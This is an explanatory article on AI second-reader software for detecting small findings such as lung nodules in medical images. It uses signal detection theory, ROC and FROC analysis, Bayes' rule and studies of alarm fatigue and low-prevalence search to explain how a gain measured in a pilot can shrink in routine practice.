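# AI Second Readers for Small Findings: Sensitivity, False Alarms and Alert Fatigue

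## Signal detection theory and the AI second reader

An AI second reader is software that examines a medical image, either after a clinician has read it or independently of that reading, and marks findings the clinician may have missed. Suppose a radiologist reports a chest CT as clear, and the software then circles a 5 mm spot near the edge of the right lung. The spot may be a nodule, which is a small rounded growth or scar, or it may be a blood vessel that crosses the slice at a right angle. The radiologist must decide whether to change the report, and looking at the image again will not always settle the question. The radiologist can also use information about how often the software marks nodules, how often it marks vessels, and how common nodules are in similar patients.

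Signal detection theory is the standard framework for analyzing such decisions. It relates the share of real findings a reader catches to the false alarms they raise. Combined with Bayes' rule, it gives the probability that a particular mark is correct. Many hospitals now face this question in practice. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

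### Ways of using the software

In the scene above, the AI works as a second reader. The radiologist finishes an unaided reading and only then sees the software's flags, which are marks or messages reporting suspected findings. A concurrent reader shows its flags from the start. Some products can work either way, including one listed in the meta-analysis *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which covers software for lung nodules on CT. The meta-analysis also lists an FDA-cleared system that processes the scan on a separate server and sends suspected findings to the hospital's image archive, for review beside the ordinary images. Reading without help first takes longer, but it leaves a record of what the radiologist thought unaided, so a researcher can identify exactly which findings the AI added.

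Triage software acts before anyone reads the scan. It may move an urgent scan to the top of the list or determine how many people need to read an examination. The feasible uses of AI depend on local practice. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* that a single radiologist usually reads each image in the United States, so the authorised devices mainly assist that radiologist or set the order of work. In many European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram, and an AI can replace one of them. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found AI used to replace one of the two readers, to triage examinations, and to annotate images for human readers who keep full authority.

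AI can raise or lower workload depending on how it is used. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an additional AI read found more cancers but raised workload by 6% and the rate of recall for further tests by 11.3%. A modelled triage arrangement, with the AI as second reader for some cases, would have cut workload by 44% but missed one cancer.

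A second reader is useful only where its errors differ from those of the first. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a hypothetical AI that detects 95% of lung nodules, working with radiologists who detect 90%. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only one nodule in 200. In practice, faint nodules are hard for both to detect, so the gain is smaller. Mastrianni and colleagues prove that when a positive call from either reader is enough to classify a patient as positive, the pair separates sick from healthy patients better if the AI and radiologist disagree more about the sick and agree more about the healthy.

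### From radar to radiology

In 1949 L. H. Garland, the president of the Radiological Society of North America, told its members that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recount that this seemed disturbing and mysterious until researchers found part of the cause. Signal detection theory explained that part, which was that some radiologists were more willing than others to call a film abnormal. The remedy was for radiologists to read all the images with a low threshold for suspicion, then read the positive ones a second time with a high threshold.

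The underlying idea dates to 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed that a sensation, such as the heaviness of a weight, varies from one trial to the next because of noise in the nervous system. How well a person can tell two weights apart can therefore be measured from their mistakes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this idea through Louis Thurstone's work of 1927 to the early 1950s, when it merged with work in engineering. Radar operators had to pick out aircraft from random echoes, and in 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published a general mathematical theory of detecting signals in noise. Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the approach to human vision the same year, and David Green and Swets wrote the classic textbook in 1966. Lee Lusted, a radiologist, brought the method into medicine during the 1960s. Swets later used it to compare imaging techniques, and the physicist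 Charles Metz explained it for clinicians in a much-cited 1978 paper.

### Evidence and the criterion

Heeger, in *Signal Detection Theory*, introduces the theory with a radiologist who searches a CT scan for a tumour. In a search for nodules, each spot on the scan gives some evidence that it is one. This evidence is a numerical score for software and a degree of suspicion for a radiologist. Real nodules give more evidence on average than vessels and scars do, but both groups vary, so a graph of how often each amount of evidence occurs shows two overlapping bell-shaped curves. Faint nodules and nodule-like vessels fall in the overlap, where no rule can sort them without error. The reader has to choose a criterion, which is the amount of evidence above which to report a spot.

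This leaves four possible outcomes. Reporting a real nodule is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a harmless spot is a false alarm, and not reporting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real nodules that the reader reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless spots that the reader reports. These two rates describe the reader's performance completely, since the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. Clinicians call the hit rate sensitivity and the correct-rejection rate specificity. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, warns that psychologists use "sensitivity" to mean the distance between the two bell curves. Calling that distance "discriminability" avoids the confusion.

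Discriminability has the symbol d' ("d-prime"), and the criterion has the symbol c. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, a reader has a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%, which give z-values of 1.50 and −0.50. Then d' = 1.50 − (−0.50) = 2.00, so the peaks of the two curves are two standard deviations apart, and c = −(1.50 − 0.50)/2 = −0.50. The value of c is zero where the curves cross and the reader favours neither answer. It is negative for a lenient reader, who reports a good deal, and positive for a strict one. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, so published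 values of c need checking against the formula used.

Separating the two quantities matters because simpler scores, such as the percentage of correct answers, mix them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new items. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and so answers 84% of items correctly. The other has rates of 98% and 50%, and answers 74% correctly. Since d' is 2.0 for both, the difference in their scores reflects how willing they are to say "old", not how good their memory is. For rare diseases, the percentage of correct answers is misleading. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) points out that if 5% of patients have a disease, a physician who calls everyone healthy will be right 95% of the time.

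The formulas assume that both curves have the normal bell shape and the same width, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as particularly doubtful. The formulas can also fail in small studies. If an AI finds all 25 nodules in a pilot, its hit rate is 100%, z is infinite and d' has no usable value. A common correction subtracts half a hit, giving 24.5 out of 25, or 98%, but the true rate could still be well below that.

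### The ROC curve

Suppose the reader with a d' of 2 changes only the criterion. At c = 0 the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 16%. A stricter reader at c = 1 has rates of 50% and 2.3%, and a more lenient one at c = −1 has rates of 98% and 50%. On a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, these pairs fall on one curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It rises steeply from the lower left corner, where the reader reports nothing, then flattens out towards the upper right corner, where the reader reports everything. The points for a reader who guesses fall on the straight diagonal beneath it.

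Changing the threshold moves the reader along the ROC curve, so more hits come with more false alarms. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, imagines two equally skilled radiologists who read mammograms, one of whom recommends a biopsy at the slightest sign of abnormality. That radiologist finds more cancers but also sends more healthy women for biopsy. To gain hits without more false alarms, the two bell curves must move farther apart, which raises the ROC curve. Better training or a sharper image can have this effect. At a false-alarm rate of 16%, increasing d' from 2 to 3 raises the hit rate from 84% to 98%. The area under the curve summarizes its height in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and is about 0.92 for a d' of 2.

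A single pair of rates can hide which of two tests is better, as an example from Metz shows. Of 1,200 patients, 200 have the disease. Test A identifies 140 of them and raises 100 false alarms among the 1,000 healthy patients. Test B identifies 80 and raises 40 false alarms. Both tests are right in 1,040 cases, an accuracy of 87%. The formulas above favor test A, provided that their assumptions hold, even though the choice seems to depend on whether misses or false alarms do more harm. Test A has a d' of about 1.8, compared with about 1.5 for test B. If the users of test A tightened its criterion until it raised only 40 false alarms, it would still identify about 104 patients, 24 more than test B.

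The same reasoning applies to any trial of an AI second reader. If radiologists find more nodules with the software than without it, they may be on a higher ROC curve, or they may have only moved along the old one. Determining which requires comparing false alarm rates with and without the software.

### Several lesions in one image: the FROC curve

Ordinary ROC analysis gives each image a single verdict, which is inadequate when the task is to locate findings. Wolfe describes a cervical smear on which a specialist correctly marks one group of abnormal cells, overlooks another and marks a third that is normal, producing a hit, a miss and a false alarm on the same slide. A chest CT poses the same problem, since it may contain several nodules or none. Under image-level scoring, a radiologist who circles a vessel in the left lung and misses a nodule in the right would get credit for correctly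 calling the scan abnormal.

The free-response ROC (FROC) curve takes location into account. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (Sun, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes the procedure, in which the reader marks every suspicious place and gives each mark a confidence score. The analyst then compares the marks with the lesions in a reference record. A mark that matches a lesion is a true positive, and any other mark is a false positive. The vertical axis shows the share of lesions found, and the horizontal axis shows the average number of false marks per image. Metz notes that the horizontal axis has no upper limit, because nobody can know in advance how many false marks an image might attract.

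Measured sensitivity and false-alarm rates depend on how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as a hit. *T-SYNTH* (2025), a study of synthetic breast images, counts a mark as correct if its centre lies within 100 pixels of the lesion's centre, or within half the diagonal of the box around the lesion. A stricter rule would turn some hits into a miss plus a false alarm, even with the same software. FROC curves are therefore comparable only if they use the same rule.

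Most screening examinations contain nothing, so the horizontal axis, the number of false marks per image, measures fairly directly how much needless checking the software creates. It can also be converted into the share of healthy patients affected. Sun and colleagues assume that the number of false marks on a clear scan follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of scattered random events. With an average of one false mark per scan, 63% of clear scans then carry at least one. Even with an average of a quarter of a mark, 22% do.

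### Prevalence and the value of a flag

Sensitivity describes patients who have the disease, and specificity describes those who do not. The radiologist with a flag on the screen needs to know something different, namely how likely the flag is to be correct. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

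Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, depends on prevalence, the share of cases that contain the finding. For test A in the example from Metz, 140 of the 240 positive results were correct, a PPV of 58%. Suppose the same test, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, were used in a population in which 1% have the disease. Among 10,000 people, it would identify 70 of the 100 who are ill and raise 990 false alarms among the 9,900 who are well, so the PPV would fall to 6.6%. Breast screening in North America finds roughly three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to Wolfe. At four per 1,000, the same test would have a PPV of 2.7%.

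A stricter criterion raises the PPV but increases the number of missed findings. The table gives the figures for a reader or AI with a d' of 2.

| Criterion c | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | PPV at 50% prevalence | PPV at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 98% | 50% | 66% | 1.9% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 75% | 3.0% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 5.1% |
| +0.5 | 69% | 6.7% | 91% | 9.5% |
| +1.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 96% | 18% |

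At 1% prevalence, even the strictest setting here misses half the disease, and more than four out of five of its flags are wrong. Better discrimination improves the PPV far more than a stricter setting does. With a d' of 3 and a sensitivity of 50%, the false-alarm rate is about 0.13%, and the PPV at 1% prevalence rises to 79%. The column for 50% prevalence resembles an enriched test set, which contains far more disease than ordinary practice. A radiologist who learns to trust flags on such a set would see a much higher share of false flags in the clinic. Prevalence is lower still among scans that a radiologist has just called clear, because the radiologist has already reported the easier findings.

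Sensitivity and specificity need not change with prevalence, because sensitivity is calculated only among patients with the disease and specificity only among those without it. Metz notes that this holds only if the criterion stays the same. Software with a fixed threshold meets that condition, but people often do not, and Mastrianni and colleagues list disease prevalence among the things that shift human thresholds. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the kind of disease. Tumours are more advanced in a clinic for patients with symptoms than in a screening programme, and the ROC curve is higher for tumours that are easier to see.

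### Small findings and the reference standard

"Sub-centimetre" means less than 10 mm across, but clinicians divide that range further. The Fleischner Society, an international body of chest imaging specialists, defines a nodule as a rounded or irregular opacity of up to 30 mm. Its 2017 guidelines for nodules found by chance divide solid ones into those below 6 mm, those of 6 to 8 mm and those above 8 mm, and recommend no routine follow-up for the smallest in patients at low risk. Lung cancer screening in the United States uses Lung-RADS, the American College of Radiology's classification scheme. The 2022 version classes a solid nodule on a first scan as benign below 6 mm, probably benign from 6 mm to just under 8 mm, and suspicious at 8 mm or more. Bowel polyps are usually called diminutive at 5 mm or less, small at 6 to 9 mm and large at 10 mm or more. Sensitivity measured across nodules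 or polyps of every size can be much higher than sensitivity for the smallest ones.

The 5 mm spot in the opening scene may be a real nodule and still be harmless. Whether the flag on it counts as a hit depends on the reference standard, the procedure a study uses to establish the truth. Metz notes that in mammography, the radiologist's task may be to detect any mass, in order to decide who needs a biopsy, or to tell malignant masses from the rest. Suppose an AI flags 100 spots on a set of chest scans, a panel of radiologists agrees that 80 are nodules, and two of these turn out to be cancer. The same flags have a PPV of 80% if the standard is the panel's judgment and 2% if it is cancer. Panels are also fallible, and Wolfe remarks that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a normal chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious.

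### Fatigue, vigilance and rare targets

Human readers can also change as they work, and the literature distinguishes between changes that are easy to confuse. Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts after receiving many false or unimportant ones. Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that physicians override about half of the rule-based warnings in electronic medical records, although either fatigue or sound judgement about poor warnings could explain that figure.

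The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection over time on a monotonous task, with or without alerts. Factory inspectors, for example, often catch fewer faulty items late in a shift. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a shift in the criterion, so measures to sharpen the inspectors' discrimination would not address it.

The low-prevalence effect is the rise in missed targets when targets are rare. Wolfe distinguishes it from the older vigilance research, in which observers watched for brief signals, because a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. In his experiments, false alarms fell as misses rose, which indicates a stricter criterion. An enriched test set largely removes this effect because its targets are common, and a short pilot gives alert fatigue little time to develop.

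## What the theory predicts when a reader receives AI flags

### The best criterion

A reader who knows how common a finding is, how well they can see it and how much harm each kind of mistake does can calculate the best criterion for reporting it. The calculation rests on a rule that *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) includes in its model of a radiologist's decision. The radiologist should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the radiologist should report anything with odds better than one to ten, which means a probability above about 9%.

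Before anyone looks at the image, the odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. The evidence in the image then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often real findings than harmless spots produce that amount of evidence. For two bell curves of equal width with peaks d' apart, the likelihood ratio at a distance c from the crossing point is e^(d'c). The best criterion lies where the odds exactly equal the cost ratio:

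[p/(1 − p)] × e^(d'c) = cost of false alarm / cost of miss

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)] / d'

With a d' of 2.2, a prevalence of 2% and equal weight on the two errors, c is ln(49)/2.2, or about 1.77. The hit rate is then only 25%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. A reader who wants to minimize total errors should therefore miss three-quarters of the findings. Few clinics would accept that, because a missed cancer usually does far more harm than a needless second look. If a miss is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, c becomes ln(49/50)/2.2, which is almost zero, and the hit rate returns to 86%.

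At 30% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, the best criterion is 0.39 and the hit rate is 76%. A reader who becomes stricter when disease is rare may therefore be following the formula, but with weights that suit a laboratory better than a clinic. The low-prevalence effect is harmful in screening because misses matter much more there than false alarms.

### From a pilot to ordinary practice

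Suppose an AI has a d' of 2.2 and a criterion of zero, so it flags 86.4% of targets and 13.6% of normal scans. A radiologist working alone finds 70% of the targets and, for simplicity, raises no false alarms. Each scan contains at most one target, and the errors of the AI and the radiologist are independent. The AI acts as a second reader, first in a pilot with an enriched test set and then in ordinary practice.

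| Per 1,000 scans | Pilot, 30% prevalence | Practice, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a target | 300 | 20 |
| Targets the radiologist finds alone | 210 | 14 |
| Missed targets that the AI flags | 78 | 5 |
| False alarms from the AI | 95 | 133 |
| PPV of a disagreement flag | 45% | 3.8% |
| False alarms per extra finding | 1.2 | 26 |

A disagreement flag marks something the radiologist has just judged absent. These flags have a much lower PPV than the AI's flags as a whole. About 11.5% of all flags are correct, but most of the correct ones mark targets the radiologist has already reported, so they add nothing. Disagreement flags, which could change the report, are correct less than 4% of the time.

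Both columns describe the same software with the same sensitivity and specificity. If the radiologist accepted every correct flag, total sensitivity would rise from 70% to 96% in either setting. A study that published only that figure would leave out the difference in workload.

However, radiologists do not accept every correct flag. If they accept 90% of them in the pilot, total sensitivity is 70% + (30% × 86.4% × 90%), or about 93%. If acceptance later falls to 50%, total sensitivity drops to 83%, and about 44% of the pilot's gain is lost. At 2% prevalence, that is about two more missed findings per 1,000 scans, which a small department could fail to notice.

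The example also optimistically assumes that radiologists dismiss every false flag. If they accepted one in 20, they would report nearly seven false findings per 1,000 scans in practice, more than the number of real findings the flags helped them catch.

### The cost of smaller targets

Small findings give weaker evidence, so the bell curves overlap more. Suppose d' falls from 2.2 to 1.5 for nodules under a centimetre, and the manufacturer lowers the threshold to keep the hit rate at 86.4%. The false-alarm rate then rises from 13.6% to about 34%. In ordinary practice, the AI would still add five findings per 1,000 scans, but it would raise 338 false alarms instead of 133, and only 1.5% of the disagreement flags would be correct.

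If the manufacturer instead held the false-alarm rate at 13.6%, the hit rate for these nodules would fall to about 66%. Either choice can look good in a brochure that lists only one of the two rates.

### When the AI and the radiologist miss the same findings

Assuming independent errors overstates the AI's benefit, because faint findings are hard for both software and radiologists. Mastrianni and colleagues measured this overlap in three sets of mammograms. Among women with cancer, the correlation between the AI's scores and the radiologists' assessments was 0.40 in images from Emory University in Atlanta, 0.45 in a Dutch study and 0.67 in a Swedish screening population. Among healthy women it was much lower, from 0.07 to 0.29. The AI therefore repeats many of the radiologist's misses, while its false alarms fall largely on scans that the radiologist has correctly cleared. A "rule-in" pair,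 in which either reader's positive result is enough, gains most from the reverse pattern, with low correlation among women with cancer and high correlation among healthy women.

The worked example shows the size of the effect. One of their models joins the two sets of scores in a bivariate normal distribution, known as a Gaussian copula. Applying it here, with the hit rates unchanged, gives these results:

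| Correlation on scans with a target | Share of the radiologist's misses that the AI flags | Extra findings per 1,000 at 30% | Extra findings per 1,000 at 2% | Highest possible total sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 78 | 5.2 | 96% |
| 0.40 | 75% | 68 | 4.5 | 93% |
| 0.67 | 66% | 59 | 4.0 | 90% |

Even with perfect correlation, the AI would add 49 findings per 1,000 scans in the pilot because its hit rate is higher than the radiologist's. If the two were equally sensitive, perfect correlation would leave the AI with nothing to add.

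The measured correlations are rough, as Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge, because the American radiologists used a coarse scale and the Swedish data recorded only whether each radiologist would recall the woman. Coarse scores tend to understate the underlying correlation, so the true loss may be larger. Correlations for breast cancer also may not apply to lung nodules or polyps. But in all three datasets, models that used the measured correlations matched the pair's observed performance better than models that assumed independence.

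### How people combine an alarm with their own evidence

Research on alarms in cockpits, factories and power stations dealt with these problems long before AI reached radiology. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treated the person and the alarm as two noisy detectors whose errors are partly correlated. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to optimize the alarm's own performance. The paper showed that this setting is not the best one for the pair, because the outcome also depends on how the person responds and how much other work they have.

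In the example, raising the AI's criterion from 0 to 0.5 would lower its hit rate to 73% but cut false alarms in practice from 133 to 54 per 1,000 scans. If radiologists accepted half of the correct flags at the old setting and 90% at the new one, the stricter AI would lead to 3.9 extra findings instead of 2.6. Experiments, including those that use a simulated second reader, would need to test whether acceptance would recover that much.

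A second model from 1985, Robinson and Sorkin's "contingent criterion" model, describes what the person should do after each response from the alarm. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) explain it in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. The person uses a lenient criterion for cases the alarm has marked and a strict one for the rest. The formula above gives the best value of each criterion when the prevalence is replaced by the probability of a target given the alarm's response.

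In the example, a flag multiplies the odds of a target by 86.4/13.6, or about 6.4, and the absence of a flag divides them by the same number. Suppose the radiologist also has a d' of 2.2 and, unlike before, can raise false alarms. The best criterion then moves down by ln(6.4)/2.2, or 0.84, after a flag and up by 0.84 without one. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criteria are about −0.85 with a flag and +0.83 without one. The size of the shift does not depend on prevalence. Rarer disease raises both criteria by the same amount, so a radiologist should keep the same gap between them in a screening clinic as in a pilot.

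The earlier studies that Bartlett and McCarley review found that people shift their criteria in the right direction, but by too little. How much this matters depends on what the person does instead of shifting far enough. If two independent detectors each have a d' of 2.2, the contingent criterion gives the pair a d' of at most 2.86. Reporting everything that either one reports gives 2.75, and settling every disagreement by coin toss gives 2.2, the same as either alone. Weighing the full evidence from both would give 3.11.

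Bartlett and McCarley compared seven such models with the performance of volunteers who judged whether a field of coloured dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The volunteers' performance came closest to the two least efficient models, and it made little difference whether the aid gave only a verdict or also indicated how strong its evidence was.

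Radiologists seem to have similar trouble. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 of them read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against a panel of five specialists, yet on average seeing its probabilities did not improve their assessments. In the fitted model, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own evidence a weight of 0.88, where both would be 1 under correct reasoning. At a weight of 0.26, a flag that should multiply the odds by 6.4 multiplies them by only 1.6.

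The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI flag based on the same shadow adds less new information than it seems to. This second error explains why AI assistance helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but made assessments worse when the AI was unsure, which underweighting alone cannot explain. The experiment showed radiologists probabilities for broad abnormalities, such as airspace opacity, so the exact weights may differ for marks on small nodules.

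### Compliance and reliance

Low prevalence also makes alarms less reliable outside medicine. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba pointed out that even a good sensor in a car will give mostly false warnings because collisions are rare. They call the PPV the posterior probability of a collision.

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means holding back when it gives none. Ideally, compliance would increase with the PPV, and reliance with the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unmarked cases that are truly clear.

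A radiologist who moves from the pilot to practice has good reason to trust the AI's flags less and their absence more, because targets are rarer in practice. Among scans that both the radiologist and the AI call clear, about one in 50 contains a target in the pilot, compared with about one in 1,000 in practice. But a radiologist who expects the AI to catch any misses may take less care over the first reading, which would lower the 70% in the example.

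Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, turned both ideas into measurements in 2012:

Compliance = c without the system − c after an alert

Reliance = c after no alert − c without the system

Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with or without a red or green cue. Changing the NPV from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on compliance with the red cues, as Meyer's analysis predicts, but changing the PPV did affect reliance on the green ones. When a quarter of the red cues were false, the students stopped using the green cues too, although 90% of those were correct. False alarms may therefore also reduce people's trust in a system when it raises no alarm, even if it is usually right.

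Other evidence conflicts with that result. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that responses to the absence of an alarm followed the NPV, regardless of the number of false alarms. But their experiments changed PPV and NPV together. Wiczorek and colleagues varied one while holding the other constant, so their study tests this point more cleanly.

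The students with the more accurate cues also did worse than the cues alone. Following the cue every time would have given them a d' of 3.03, but they reached 2.05 in their first block with cues and 2.39 in the second. Besides underusing good cues, people can find bad warnings hard to ignore. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* describes an earlier experiment by Meyer in which participants kept responding to warnings that carried no information. They found the warnings hardest to ignore when these were part of the display they were judging, as a circle drawn on a scan is.

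### When ignoring flags is rational

A radiologist who faces a disagreement flag can look again or move on. Looking again is worthwhile if

PPV × chance of recognising a real target × harm of a miss > cost of the second look

If a reader has a 90% chance of recognizing a flagged target, checking a flag in the pilot is worthwhile when a miss is at least about 2.5 times as bad as a second look. In routine practice, a miss must be 30 times as bad. Missing a possible cancer easily meets that threshold. If a second look takes ten seconds, the 138 disagreement flags per 1,000 scans take 23 minutes, or about four and a half minutes per flagged target. For a tiny nodule that would need no follow-up anyway, that time may be wasted, and a radiologist who skips such flags may be using good judgment.

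Experiments by Manzey and colleagues show how closely people's behaviour fits this reasoning. Students ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that warned of faulty containers. The alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied only how common the faults were, so the PPV ranged from 10% to 90%.

In the first experiment, the students could not check an alarm, and they lost the same number of points for either kind of error, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy when the PPV was below 50%. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms. Another 16 obeyed some and ignored others, which earns fewer points when most alarms are false, and three obeyed nearly all of them.

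In a second experiment, students could check each alarm against the plant's own data, which took them away from their other task for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms en masse, almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time, though they got less done on the other task. Nearly doubling the time for a check changed little, but when the researchers added a third task, three of the 12 students with the least reliable alarms ignored more than 90% of them.

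These results suggest that people won't necessarily ignore a system with many false alarms if checking is easy and they have time to do it. This is probably too optimistic for radiology. In the simulated plant, a check always showed whether an alarm was real, but a second look at a 5 mm spot may not settle the question. The sessions were also short, so they provide little evidence about how people respond after months of false flags.

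An override rate alone cannot distinguish alert fatigue from sensible selection. A radiologist who selects sensibly should respond to each flag according to how likely it is to be correct and how important the finding is, and should still examine flags that the AI marks with high confidence. A fatigued radiologist would respond less to flags of the same quality after seeing many others, even when flags of that kind are usually right. The first weeks after a pilot are difficult to interpret, because a radiologist used to flags that are correct 45% of the time has to learn that the figure is now below 4%. A decline in response that soon levels off would fit learning, but one that continues while the PPV and caseload stay the same is more likely to be due to fatigue.

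### Four ways a pilot gain can shrink

The gain may shrink simply because there are fewer targets. In the example, this reduces the extra findings from 78 to 5 per 1,000 scans, even though the radiologist and the AI are as skilled as before. This cause can be identified from the prevalence and the PPV of disagreement flags, both judged by the same reference standard as in the pilot, but not from sensitivity.

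If the radiologist's own criterion becomes stricter, hits and false alarms both fall in the first, unaided reading, while d' stays the same. Suppose a more realistic radiologist finds 70% of targets with a 5% false-alarm rate, then becomes stricter and finds 55% with a 2% rate. At 2% prevalence, the AI would now flag 7.8 missed targets per 1,000 scans instead of 5.2, so counting the findings it adds would make it look more useful. But if the radiologist accepts 90% of correct flags, total sensitivity would fall from 93% to 90%. Detecting the shift requires a record of what the radiologist reported before seeing the flags.

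If the unaided reading has not changed, the loss may come from a weaker response to flags. Researchers can check this by measuring the share of correct disagreement flags that radiologists accept, which fell from 90% to 50% in the example. They also need the share of false flags that radiologists accept. If both shares have fallen, radiologists are demanding more evidence before they act on a flag, whether because of fatigue or sound judgment. If they accept fewer correct flags but just as many false ones, they have become worse at telling the two apart.

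The remaining possibility is lower discriminability, meaning a smaller d'. If the d' of the radiologist with the 5% false-alarm rate fell from about 2.2 to 1.8 and the criterion stayed the same, hits would drop from 70% to 63% and false alarms would rise to 7%. Tiredness or a run of smaller or fainter lesions could cause this. The AI's hit rate on the same scans can help distinguish the two causes, because software does not tire. If the AI's hit rate has also fallen, the cases have probably become harder, and if only the radiologist's has fallen, tiredness is the more likely cause. Having radiologists read matched sets of scans early and late in a session would be a more direct test.

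Telling a lower d' from a stricter criterion requires a reliable false-alarm rate. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that many standard vigilance tests cannot supply one because participants make too few false alarms. The radiologist in the worked example makes none, so a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 60% could mean either greater caution or poorer discrimination.

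## Laboratory tests with rare targets and a simulated AI

### Rare targets without an AI

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search displays for a target and varied how often one was present. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

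Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect among breast radiologists at work. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 showing a cancer and 50 from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. Over nine months, they inserted these cases under invented names into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. Only one radiologist read each case. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, this time knowing they were in a study.

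The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. They raised false alarms on 20% of the normal cases in the clinic and 27% in the session, but that difference could be due to chance. In the session, at least one of the six readers found every one of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and all six found seven of them. The cancers varied widely in type and size. Evans and colleagues saw no sign that the higher miss rate in the clinic was confined to small cancers, but 15 misses are too few to settle that.

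The study included only 50 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval around a miss rate of 30% runs from about 19% to 44%. The clinic and the laboratory session also differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more careful with what seemed to be real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. But a false alarm in the session sent nobody for further tests, so the radiologists had less reason to avoid one. A comparison that varied only prevalence would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of their screening cases had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

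### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert attribute the low-prevalence effect to two changes in the reader. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, and they give up the search sooner. Kunar cites eye-tracking evidence for the second change. Volunteers looking for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target. A habit of pressing the "absent" key, which other researchers suggested as the cause, cannot explain the whole effect, because much of it remains when volunteers can correct their slips.

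A stricter criterion leaves the measured d' unchanged, but a shorter search lowers it. If a reader with a d' of 2.2 and a criterion of zero searches only 80% of each image, hits fall from 86% to 69%. False alarms fall from 14% to 11%, because harmless spots in the unsearched part also go unreported. The standard formulas then give a d' of about 1.7 and a criterion of about 0.4, even though the reader judges the spots they look at as well as before.

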